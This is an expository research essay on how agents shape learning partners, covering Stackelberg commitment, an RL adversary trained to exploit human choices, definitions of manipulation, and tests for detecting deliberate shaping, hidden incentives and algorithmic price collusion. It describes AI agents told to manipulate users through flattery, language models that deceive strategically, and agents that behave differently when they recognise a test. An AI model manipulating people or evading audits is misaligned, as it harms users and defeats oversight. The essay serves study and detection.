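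The same market shows why imitation is hard to exploit. Suppose one firm, the imitator, copies whichever output earned more in the last round, and both firms start at the equilibrium output of 36. The leader raises its output to 54, the Stackelberg quantity, expecting the imitator to cut back. Both firms' profits fall, but the leader still earns more, 972 against 648, so the imitator copies the 54 and both firms earn nothing. The leader's best reply is now to cut its own output to 27. The imitator then earns 1,458 to the leader's 729, so it keeps producing 54.

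An imitator ignores what its other actions would have earned, so the leader can't use bait to make one of them look good or losses to make one look bad. The leader can only set an example, and in this market the imitator copies it only when the leader has earned more than the imitator. When the leader tries to commit, it ends up with the smaller profit it had planned for the other firm.

### An adversary trained on human choices

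A human teacher has to guess how their partner learns, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, estimated this from data. They fitted a recurrent neural network to the choices of people performing a task, so that it could predict a person's next choice from everything that had happened so far. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against this simulated person, and tested it on new participants. The adversary succeeded in all three tasks.

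In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary's goal was to make them favour one, the target. Before each choice, it selected which options would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over 100 choices. Participants chose the target about 70 per cent of the time.

The limit on rewards allows a useful comparison with the simplest fixed policy, which would reward each option at random a quarter of the time. Under that policy, neither option would have looked better, and participants would have had no reason to favour the target. The extra 20 percentage points come from the timing of the rewards. Ideally, the adversary would assign rewards to both options on trials when the participant was about to choose the target, so that the other option's rewards went uncollected. The participant would then see only the target produce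 rewards.

This rules out constant play but not every fixed policy. An adversary could still follow a fixed rule such as "after the participant has chosen the target twice in a row, reward both options". Dezfouli and colleagues did not train the best rule of this kind, so it is unclear how much the adversary gained from tracking the participant's longer history.

The second task tested self-control. Participants had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, rarer one. The adversary could choose when the rare shapes appeared but could not add more of them. Its ordering caused about a quarter more errors than a random order. A good schedule set in advance might have caused as many errors as this adversary, which watched each response.

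The third task was a ten-round trust game, with the participant as investor and the adversary as trustee. In each round the investor had 20 units and could hand over any amount. That amount was tripled, and the trustee chose how much to return. A trustee trained to maximise its own earnings tended to return a lot in the early rounds and little in the later ones, and it earned more than one that returned random shares. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a trustee to even out the two players' earnings, and it did so.

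A random trustee is a weak baseline because it is not trying to influence anyone. A stronger one is a trustee that always returns slightly more than a third of the tripled amount. An investor who cared only about money would learn to hand over all 20 units, and the trustee would keep almost 40 per round, or about 400 in total. A trustee that returned half for five rounds and nothing afterwards would keep at most 150 in the first half, so it would need more than 250 in the second half to beat this. The investor would have to hand over at least 84 of its last 100 units while getting nothing back. Keeping to the fixed share for nine rounds and returning nothing in the tenth would earn about 420 with much less risk.

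Real investors may refuse an offer that leaves them with barely any profit, so 400 is probably too high for human partners. Only an experiment with a trained fixed trustee could show how much lower the figure should be. Balaguer and colleagues tested only a trained fixed policy on human groups, and Dezfouli and colleagues tested only a changing policy on people.

### Learners who expect a betrayal

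Unlike the algorithms in earlier sections, human learners can suspect a change before seeing one. A lender in period 8 of the trust game may refuse to lend because lenders lost their money in the eighth period of earlier sequences, or because they have worked out that the borrower has nothing left to protect. The model of Camerer and colleagues attributes the refusal to the first cause, and gives strong weight to the same period in earlier sequences. But the second cause would produce much the same record of play.

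There is evidence that people come to anticipate each other's learning. Camerer and colleagues estimated this in a guessing game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to some fraction of the average wins. In their first game of ten rounds, about 24 per cent of players chose as if they were forecasting how the others would adapt, compared with 77 per cent of players in their second game.

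This suspicion makes the two routes harder to tell apart. One borrower might intend to repay all eight loans, and another to repay six and default on any that follow. If lenders stop lending after six periods, the second borrower never gets the chance to default. Both earn 380 and leave identical records, so the first can't show that it would have kept repaying. Because the lenders expected a betrayal, the honest borrower earns 100 points less than the 480 it would have earned if they had trusted it throughout.

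The payoff of a steady human teacher can therefore understate what a fixed policy would earn if the learner knew it was fixed. The payoff of a teacher who switches can overstate what switching would earn from a learner who suspected it, because the learner may be naive about the switch, as a first-time participant may be. Experimenters could separate these effects by pairing people with a computer that follows a fixed policy and telling only half of them, truthfully, that it will never change. The difference in the computer's payoff between the two halves would measure how much suspicion lowers it. A third group, paired with a computer that does change its policy, would show how much the computer gains by switching when people are free to suspect it.

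## What a changing policy says about manipulation

An investigator cannot identify manipulation just by checking whether an agent's policy has changed. People who have been betrayed once tend to treat a change of policy as a sign of bad faith, and this easily generalises to the mistaken view that a leader influences the learner openly if it holds one policy and manipulates the learner if it changes its policy.

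There is some reason to call a changing policy manipulative. When the leader holds one mixed strategy, the learner's past experience is accurate evidence of what it will meet next. A buyer who faces a posted price of 1/2 learns to buy only when the item is worth at least that much. By contrast, Braverman and colleagues' seller got the buyer to pay 1 for items worth 1/4 by using free items to create an expectation, which the seller then broke.

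The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes two recent definitions that fit this contrast. Robert Noggle holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and Massimo Renzo holds that it intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons for acting. A buyer who overpays because of earlier free items is mistaken about the strategy they face, but a learner that has settled on the best response to a fixed strategy is not.

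Under Hartline's definition of manipulability, a leader who only makes a fixed commitment does not manipulate the learner, however badly the learner fares. But in game theory the word "manipulation" carries no moral judgement. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) uses the term for a player's departures from its short-term best response, which distort what the other player learns about that player. The paper shows that under a fixed learning rule, a larger budget for such departures can reduce the other player's regret.

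### Fixed policies

Suppose a city charges drivers £5 to enter the centre at peak hours and posts the charge on a sign that every driver can read. The city wants drivers to change their habits, and some do. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, a 2024 article, defines manipulation as hidden influence and puts incentives in a separate category. The toll is fixed and benign, as the inference predicts.

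Extortion is also a fixed policy. Against Press and Dyson's extortioner with a factor of 3, the learner earns 1.91 points per round by cooperating fully and 1 by always defecting. Extortion doesn't require secrecy, because the leader could publish its four probabilities and cooperating fully would still be the learner's best reply, as long as the leader would not back down.

Philosophers would disagree about whether this fixed policy is coercion or manipulation, but it is objectionable either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joseph Raz's view that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation perverts the way the person decides. By that test, extortion counts as coercion, because the learner reasons well about poor options. Others count pressure as manipulation if it falls short of coercion. For Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, pressure becomes coercive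 when nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it. A learner who gives up 0.91 points per round by refusing might well resist, so on their account the extortioner may be a manipulator.

A fixed policy can also mislead. The argument for the inference assumed that the learner would eventually respond well to what it faced, but many people never get the feedback they would need to do so. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90 per cent survive it than if told that 10 per cent die. A surgeon who uses the first wording with every patient follows a fixed policy, and a patient who has the operation only once has no chance to learn from it.

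*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six language models in six settings. In one, a model sells a product while a scripted buyer asks five factual questions. In another, agents can pledge a contribution to a common pool and then decide privately how much to give. The paper distinguishes misrepresenting facts, as a seller might, from misrepresenting one's future actions, as a pledging agent might. A search for changes of policy would target bait-and-switch, which misrepresents future actions, but would miss a seller that lies about every defective product, because that seller's policy is fixed. The investigator also couldn't rely on a model's record in one setting to predict its behaviour in another, since the rankings of the models by how much they manipulated had an average correlation of only 0.055 across the first five settings.

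### Changing policies

The mediator in the stag hunt withdrew its promise once both hunters had switched from hare to stag, and they had no reason to switch back. A driving instructor who gradually stops using the dual controls also changes policy as the learner improves. In both cases, the learners are better off.

The borrower who repays seven loans and defaults on the eighth also changes policy after the other side has adapted. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), researchers told AI agents to lead users towards bad decisions, and some of the agents changed policy in the same way. In one scenario, a user wonders whether to report unethical behaviour at work. The agent first wins him over by complimenting his father, and later reassures him that following its suggestion is in his own interests. Simulated users complied more often with agents that had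 planned their strategy, and those agents scored lower on measures of detected manipulation.

The instructor and the borrower differ in whether the behaviour they taught still benefits the learner after the change. The pupil still benefits from driving without help, but the lender no longer benefits from lending to this borrower. We cannot tell this from the timetable alone. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription follows the same schedule for every customer, but it is a fair introduction for those who find the product worth its price and a trap for those who keep paying out of habit.

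### A leader that is only learning

An agent's policy may also change because the agent is learning. Hartline has two players take turns best-responding to each other in a version of rock-paper-scissors where ties also have payoffs. If the first player starts with rock and the second with scissors, the second switches to paper, then the first switches to scissors, and so on. They cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever, although neither is steering the other.

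Learning can even produce the same record as shaping. Suppose the leader in the Top and Bottom game starts by playing Top for no reason. It updates its policy only once, after round 500, by picking whichever action would have earned more against the learner's moves so far. The learner happened to play Right in the first round, when its totals were level, and has played Left ever since. Top and Bottom earn the leader the same amount against Left, but Bottom would have earned 4 points more in the first round. The leader therefore switches to Bottom for the rest of the game and collects about 900 points.

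These are the same moves the shaper makes in every round, and they harm the learner just as much. But this leader never considered how the learner would react. It would have opened with Top even if the learner could not learn, whereas the shaper plays Top because of how that changes the learner's totals.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) makes a similar distinction about deception by language models. A misleading output may be a side effect of training, or the model may have selected it to advance an objective, and a single false statement can fit both explanations. Better training signals can correct a side effect, but strategic deception calls for constraints on the model's objectives and ways to detect when its goals have diverged from its developers'.

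### Four criteria

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) proposes that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Under the paper's own definition, which uses the first three, a system is manipulative if it intentionally and covertly acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person or another agent. The table applies all four criteria to the five cases. The test for covertness is whether the influence would still work if the learner knew the leader's whole policy and could respond to it.

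| Case | Policy | Does the leader gain by changing the learner? | Does it act for that reason? | Would it work if disclosed? | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll | Fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies by driver |
| Extortion | Fixed | Yes | If chosen for its effect | Yes | Better than mutual defection, worse than mutual cooperation |
| Promise withdrawn in the stag hunt | Changing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better |
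| Default on the last loan | Changing | Yes | Yes | No | Worse for the last lender, better for the others |
| Leader that updates once | Changing | Yes | No | No | Worse than if it had foreseen the switch |

**Incentive.** All five leaders gain from a change in the learner, so they have an incentive to influence it by either route. The theory behind the distinction helps show how strong the incentive is to choose one route over the other. By the theorem of Deng and colleagues, a leader has no lasting incentive to vary its play against a learner without swap regret, but it may have a large one against a learner that chooses actions by their total past payoffs.

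**Intent.** A change that follows the learner's progress is some evidence of intent, since an agent that waits until the learner trusts it before defecting seems to be tracking that trust. But a preset timetable or a fixed policy can be just as deliberate. The Good Shepherd's trainers, for example, chose its policy for its effect on learners. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that even good evidence of a deceptive mechanism may not show whether the objective behind it came from training, a prompt or the software around the model. The agent that praised the user's father got its objective from the researchers' instructions.

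Some philosophers doubt that manipulation requires an intention to mislead. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a website that automatically tests several designs and keeps the one that sells most. That design may make a subscription exhausting to cancel, although the owner only wanted sales. Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and the method was not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. On this view, the website manipulates its customers with a design that stays fixed once the test is over. The leader that updates once might also count as manipulative, because it picks whatever earns more without regard to the learner's reasons.

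Regulators may have to rely on less direct evidence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to an AI system based on its designers, its users, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Zaman and colleagues instead define manipulation by a model's outputs and make no claim about its intentions.

The inference is strongest for covertness. A betrayal usually works only if the other side doesn't expect it, and a leader that will never change has no future change to conceal. If the learner in the Top and Bottom game knew the leader's rule and best-responded to it, the leader would lose 1,000 points instead of gaining 900. This matches Alan Strudler's definition of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as influence that succeeds only because the target is unaware of how it works.

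Still, the stag hunt promise would work even if it were disclosed, while the salesman's lies would not, although he tells the same ones every day. The disclosure criterion also depends on what the learner already knows. Once lenders in the loan game expected a late default, the borrower's plan was no longer secret, although it had not changed. It is hard to say what disclosure would mean for multiplicative weights, because the algorithm has no beliefs about the leader that an announcement could change.

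Scholars disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Klenk argues that customers who struggle to cancel a subscription often know perfectly well what the company is doing to them. He also worries that defining manipulation as hidden puts the burden on victims to spot it. The encyclopedia entry points out that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. Newer definitions also differ on covertness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) focuses on exploiting weaknesses in people's judgement, and says only that this is often covert.

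**Harm.** Whether the learner is harmed depends on what the outcome is compared with. The borrower's first seven lenders each earn 30 points more than if they had kept their money, and the eighth loses 110. Together they end up with 100 points more than if they had made no loans, but 140 fewer than if the borrower had always repaid. In the Top and Bottom game, the learner finishes with nothing. It would have averaged 0.1 per round if the leader had always played Top, which is as good for the leader as any other commitment, and 0.55 if it had foreseen the switch. A fixed policy can harm the learner more than that. The leader who always goes to the opera leaves its partner with 1 point per round, when the partner could have had 2 at the football.

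Most recent work separates the question of whether manipulation has occurred from the question of whether it is harmful. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) establishes whether an influence is manipulation before evaluating it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the harm of undermining someone's reasoning, which they think manipulation always does, from the harm of a bad outcome, which may not follow. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

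In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model argue for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. They told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another gave it a hidden goal without telling it to use those tactics. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. So an investigator who knew exactly what an agent did would still need to measure how it affected the people it talked to.

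### Which comparison to run

An investigator who knows whether the leader's policy changed can tell how the influence could have worked and what to compare the leader's behaviour with. If the leader held one policy, the learner adapted to the policy itself, and the useful comparison is with a different policy. For the opera-goer, an obvious choice is going to the football, which it would have done if it had taken its partner's habits as given. If the leader changed its policy, the useful comparison is with the best policy it could have held throughout, since the difference shows what the change achieved.

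Neither comparison shows what the leader intended or what the learner knew, and a large difference in the second comparison doesn't necessarily mean harm. For example, shaping raises the learner's average from 0.1 to 0.5 in the version of Top and Bottom where the learner gets an extra point whenever the leader plays Bottom. The surgeon's choice of words would show no difference, because it never changes.

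## Detecting deliberate shaping

To show that an agent deliberately shaped a learner, an investigator needs separate evidence that the agent changed what the learner settled on, that it stood to gain from the change, and that it acted for that reason. A record of play is not enough to establish any of these, because it doesn't show what the learner would have done with a different partner.

The table compares the Top and Bottom run with three alternatives. All four last 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

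| Leader | Leader's total | Learner's total | Learner's later replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 times, then Bottom 500 times | 900 | 0 | Right |
| The same moves in random order | about −960 on average | about −20 on average | Mid and Right |
| A naive learner that updates every round | nearly −2,000 | nearly 1,000 | Mid |
| Top in every round | 0 | 100 | Left |

The investigator needs a copy of the learner or a good model of how it updates to produce the alternatives. Nobody can return a human learner to an earlier state, so the investigator has to compare groups of people or rely on a model.

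### The same moves in another order

Shuffling the leader's moves keeps how often it played each action but removes any plan in their order. In a shuffled run, the learner plays Right while Tops outnumber Bottoms so far, and the leader's gains and losses over such a stretch cancel out. While Bottoms outnumber Tops, the learner plays Mid and the leader loses 2 points per round. Bottoms are ahead half the time on average, but any share from none of the game to all of it is about equally likely, so the leader's total falls between about 0 and −2,000. The leader actually earned 900 points, far outside this range, so those points must come from the order of its moves.

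A different mixture would not have earned them either, because the Stackelberg value of this game is 0. In other games, the shaper's own frequencies may make a poor fixed policy, and comparing its result with shuffled play then overstates what the timing achieved. Braverman and colleagues' seller gave the item away for 600 rounds and charged 1 for the next 600, earning 400. With the same prices in random order, a buyer would pay 1/2 on average, and the seller would earn about 225. The best fixed price earns 300, so the seller gained only 100 by changing its terms, rather than the 175 suggested by the shuffled comparison.

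Shuffling can also give a false positive for a fixed policy with memory. Press and Dyson's extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 with a partner who always cooperates, and earns 3.73 per round. Shuffling its moves breaks their connection with the partner's moves, so a partner that judges strategies by their long-run score would learn to defect. The extortioner's score would then drop to 0.36, even though it never changed its policy.

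To deal with this, the investigator can estimate how the leader responded to the previous round, averaged over the whole record, and replay that rule from the start. For the extortioner, the replay would reproduce the original payoff. In the Top and Bottom record, the leader switched to Bottom once in about 500 rounds that followed Top and Left, and never switched back. A fixed rule with those probabilities switches at a random time. If it then stays with Bottom, it loses about 390 points on average, so a one-round memory doesn't account for the 900 points.

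### A naive learner in the same role

The investigator can also replace the suspected shaper with a naive learner. In the Top and Bottom game, a naive learner soon plays Bottom every time and loses nearly 2 points per round. The difference shows that the suspected shaper did something that ordinary self-interested learning would not usually produce.

A leader outscoring naive learners doesn't show that it had to change its policy. In the gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues found that two naive learners who started together earned 5.56 each per episode, compared with 22.44 for Shaper and 16.16 for the trained fixed policy. The fixed policy therefore achieved about 63 per cent of Shaper's lead over the naive pair.

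Skill could also explain part of such a lead, because a shaper has usually had far more practice than its partner. Khan and colleagues checked this by freezing an agent from a fully trained naive pair and giving it a new partner. The frozen agent earned 6.33, so experience alone added less than a point.

One run may not be enough to tell a shaper from a naive learner. In the game of chicken in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, every pair of naive learners settled on an outcome where one player earned about 3 and the other about 1, while the trained shaper averaged 2.98. A single game in which the suspect earned 3 would be weak evidence of shaping, since a naive learner does as well about half the time.

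The result also depends on which naive learner the investigator chooses. One that opens with Top and updates only once, after 500 rounds, can make exactly the same moves as the shaper. If the investigator picks a replacement that updates every round, the comparison rules out that kind of naive learner but doesn't test the one that updates once.

### Building a drift baseline

Some of the change in a learner may be natural drift, change that would have happened without anyone trying to steer it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to estimate this drift for systems that choose what content to show people. The paper represents a user's preferences at step $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x$, so that the product $x \cdot u_t$ measures how much the user engages with the item.

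Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to infer each user's next preferences from logs of what the user saw and chose. They use an assumed rule for how people choose to turn the inferred preferences into a predicted choice, and score the network by how well that prediction matches the user's actual choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it select some items, predict the user's choice in the same way, add that choice to the history, and repeat.

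They then measure how far a recommender $\pi$ has moved users from a set of comparison preferences, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user chooses and $u_t^{\pi}$ is the preferences the user has developed under the recommender. The distance is large if users engage with items that would otherwise have interested them little. For the comparison, Carroll and colleagues use either the user's initial preferences or the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that shows random items.

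The method was tested on simulated users. Those with certain preferences were more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving users to those preferences. The distances in the table follow from the reported engagement scores.

| Recommender | Total engagement | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from drift with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
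| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' preferences about twice as far as the short-sighted one. The penalty removed nearly all of this movement but also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. A negative distance means that the chosen items suited users' initial preferences better than their later ones.

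These figures assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues used their trained model instead, the long-term recommender's estimated distance from random drift fell from 8.58 to 3.53. The model still ranked this recommender as worse than the penalised one, but it missed more than half of the shift. An investigator could therefore trust such a model to compare two systems and still badly underestimate how much either influences people.

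The choice of baseline is harder to defend than the estimation. If the baseline is users' initial preferences, every change counts as suspicious, including a change of mind after a good argument. A random feed avoids this problem but also influences users, and in the simulation it moved them in the opposite direction from the long-term recommender. It also depends on the catalogue, so if 90 per cent of the items are sport, about 90 per cent of the feed will be too. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences people would develop if they could see and absorb all the available content, but nobody can collect data on that. They use the random recommender as an approximation and treat a large distance from it as a reason to investigate further.

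The Top and Bottom game has the same problem, because the learner can't play without a partner. A partner who cared only about the current round would always play Bottom, and the learner would earn about 1,000 points. A partner who always played Top would leave it with 100. One who tossed a coin would leave it with about zero, the same as the shaper did. The shaper therefore lowered the learner's score by about 1,000 points, 100 points or nothing, depending on which partner counts as having no influence.

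### Testing for hidden incentives

The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, although it had no reason to plan for their future choices. A measured effect is therefore weak evidence of an incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learning systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will face later. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. A system may fail to pursue an incentive because it isn't capable enough, and a more capable version with the same goals might start to pursue it.

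Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a system would almost certainly pursue an incentive if it were revealed. In one, the system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss in the current round. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and reduces the loss later. The system fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for that number.

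The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The researchers told the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, a method that runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but agents that happened to cooperate collected higher rewards over time, so the training method copied them. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

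Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs without any outer process. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current reward. The algorithm attributes the higher reward to the current move, so the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

The stated objective was the same in the runs that passed and the runs that failed, so an investigator cannot rule out an incentive to shape by reading an agent's reward function alone. The investigator also needs to know how the developers trained the agent and which versions they kept.

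The Top and Bottom game would make a similar test if the leader lost 0.01 points each time it played Top. An agent that maximized only its score in the current round would have no reason to play Top. A shaper would lose 5 points over the first 500 rounds and earn 900 in the rest. The investigator would have to repeat the test with many new agents, since any one of them might play Top by accident.

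Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whoever came next. This reduced failures to nearly the normal level in both tests, though with small populations and constant copying the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Rotation did not work well in a larger simulation of news recommendation. In that simulation, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders and larger shifts in users' interests, but the extra shift appeared only in systems with an accuracy above 60 per cent, so an agent that passes such a test while it is weak may fail it later.

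### Taking the incentive away

Another way to find out what an incentive contributes is to train a second agent without it and compare the two. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe how to do this when part of the environment, such as a person's political views, is "delicate", meaning that designers find it hard to say what they want for it and that deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. If the agent's actions affect the delicate part, and that part affects the reward, the agent has an incentive to control it.

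Write $Z_a$ for the state the delicate part would be in if the agent took action $a$. An ordinary agent chooses $a$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_a)\big],$$

while an agent with a path-specific objective maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big],$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action. The second agent gets no credit for changing the delicate part, because its score always uses the state that the default action would have produced.

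In Farquhar and colleagues' illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate and the default leaves them on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing them, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it can still use circumstances it had no incentive to create.

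For the leader in the Top and Bottom game, the delicate part is the learner's running totals. A path-specific objective would score the leader's moves against the replies the learner would have given to some default partner. Bottom's payoff is at least as high as Top's against every reply, so if the default replies included Right at some point, the leader would play Bottom throughout. It would have no reason to spend 500 rounds on Top. The difference between its play and the shaper's would be good evidence that the original objective rewarded shaping.

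The new leader would still influence the learner, which would settle on Mid. Farquhar and colleagues also found that influence remained in a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their interests drifted even when a recommender chose topics at random. Removing an agent's incentive to influence others therefore makes the agent safe only if its unintended influence is harmless.

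The method also needs a default, which raises the same disagreement about what counts as no influence. Over more than one time step, the objective requires knowing how the same person would have developed under two different histories, which experiments alone cannot establish. Farquhar and colleagues rely on simulations or extra assumptions for this.

### Resetting the learner

An investigator who has a finished agent can reset the learner to an earlier state during play and watch whether the agent starts teaching again. Suppose the leader in the Top and Bottom game follows a responsive rule and plays Top until Mid's deficit equals the number of rounds left. After round 700, the investigator sets the learner's totals back to zero. The leader returns to Top for 150 rounds, then plays Bottom for the last 150 and earns about 270 points. Its return to Top shows that its play depends on the learner's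 state.

The leader must be able to detect the reset. If it calculates the learner's totals from its own past moves and ignores the learner's replies, it will carry on as before.

A simple reset also produces false alarms. If the investigator restores a learner to an earlier state in which it was defecting, tit-for-tat will start defecting too, because it copies the learner's last move. The investigator can avoid this by comparing learners whose recent moves are the same. Suppose 500 rounds remain and two learners have both played Left against Top for the last ten rounds. Mid trails Right by 500 points in the first learner's totals and by 100 in the second's. If the responsive shaper can see these totals, it plays Bottom against the first learner and Top against the second. An agent interested only in the next reply has no reason to treat them differently, since both are about to play Left.

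The test misses a shaper that follows a timetable. After the reset in round 700, such a leader would keep playing Bottom. The learner would switch to Mid almost at once, and the leader would lose about 600 points over the remaining rounds. Because the leader would not react, it would appear not to be shaping the learner, although somebody may have designed the timetable to exploit this learner. Such a shaper could be detected by changing the order of the leader's moves.

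The test also misses a fixed policy that somebody chose for its effect on learning. Khan and colleagues' experiment with a learner that stopped updating comes close to a reset test, and the Good Shepherd agent didn't react, although the researchers had trained it to influence learners. To find the influence in a policy like this, an investigator would have to look at the training, for example by training a second agent in the same way with partners that never adapt. In the prisoner's dilemma, that agent would learn to defect all the time if its partners ignored its moves. If the original agent learned extortion instead, it did so because its partners could adapt.

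A learner that suddenly forgets 700 rounds is easy to notice, and an agent that recognises the reset as a test may behave differently while the test lasts. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) raises this problem for regulators who run pricing algorithms on simulated markets. It cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal to warn that a product may conceal from its testers what it does in normal use. An agent that doesn't react to a reset may therefore still be a shaper. A clear reaction is stronger evidence, but only that the agent responds to the learner's behaviour, which it could do without trying to shape what the learner settles on.

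Recent experiments with AI agents have mostly tested whether shaping works. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* and the 2026 experiments by Weis and colleagues measured how one trained agent affected another. Neither tested whether an outsider could distinguish deliberate shaping from ordinary learning.

### Auditing prices

Regulators may have to judge a pricing algorithm by its behaviour. Its code may be secret, and Hartline notes that the code may contain no sign of an intention to collude even if the algorithm has learned to keep prices high.

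Hartline, Long and Zhang propose that sellers log data while their algorithms are in use and that regulators estimate each seller's swap regret from the data. A seller passes if its estimated regret is low. To show what other prices would have earned, the algorithm posts each possible price at least occasionally and records how likely it was to do so. A sale at a price posted 2 per cent of the time then counts as 50 sales. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that sellers try every price. For prices a seller never posts, the audit uses whatever demand would make the seller's regret highest, within the limits set by the data. The audit evaluates the outcome of a particular run, not the algorithm that produced it.

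An audit for external regret would be easier to pass, but it would miss some manipulation. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based rival into posting high prices for a fixed share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in a competitive outcome, and neither has any lasting external regret.

A seller may also pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and a buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, and coordination to about 0.60 and 0.66. If the lower-cost seller posts 0.60 while its rival posts 0.66, it earns only about 0.006 less per round than at its best price, 0.52. But 0.60 would be its best price if its cost were 0.26, so a regulator who cannot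 rule out that cost has to pass it. The 2025 paper reports the same problem in simulations, where sellers using Q-learning failed the audit when the regulator knew their costs precisely and passed when it allowed for a wide range.

Even a perfect regret audit would not identify the shaper in the Top and Bottom game, because the audit detects the player that responded badly to what it faced, and here that is the player being exploited. The learner has a swap regret of 450 points and would fail, while the leader would pass. When the learner played Left, Top and Bottom gave the leader the same payoff, and when the learner played Right, Bottom gave the leader more. Apart from the opening round, the leader could not have earned more against the replies it received.

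With a fixed commitment, the reverse can be true. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers competing for a buyer who will pay up to 1. Production costs nothing and the cheaper seller makes the sale, so competition should bring the price close to zero. Economists usually explain lasting high prices by threats to punish any seller who undercuts, or by a seller's failure to maximise its profit. The paper shows that prices can stay high without threats if one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other draws its prices from a suitable fixed distribution.

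Suppose the leader draws a new price in every round, and the probability that it is at least $p$ is $1/(ep)$ for any $p$ between $1/e$ (about 0.37) and 1, where $e$ is about 2.718. If the learner charges slightly less than $p$, it makes the sale with that probability and earns about

$$p \times \frac{1}{ep} = \frac{1}{e},$$

whichever price in the range it chooses. A slight tilt in the leader's distribution is enough to make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The leader then makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, and earns

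$$\int_{1/e}^{1} p \cdot \frac{1}{ep^2}\, dp = \frac{1}{e}.$$

The buyer pays $2/e$ on average, or about 0.74, which is also the level that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' numerical results point to.

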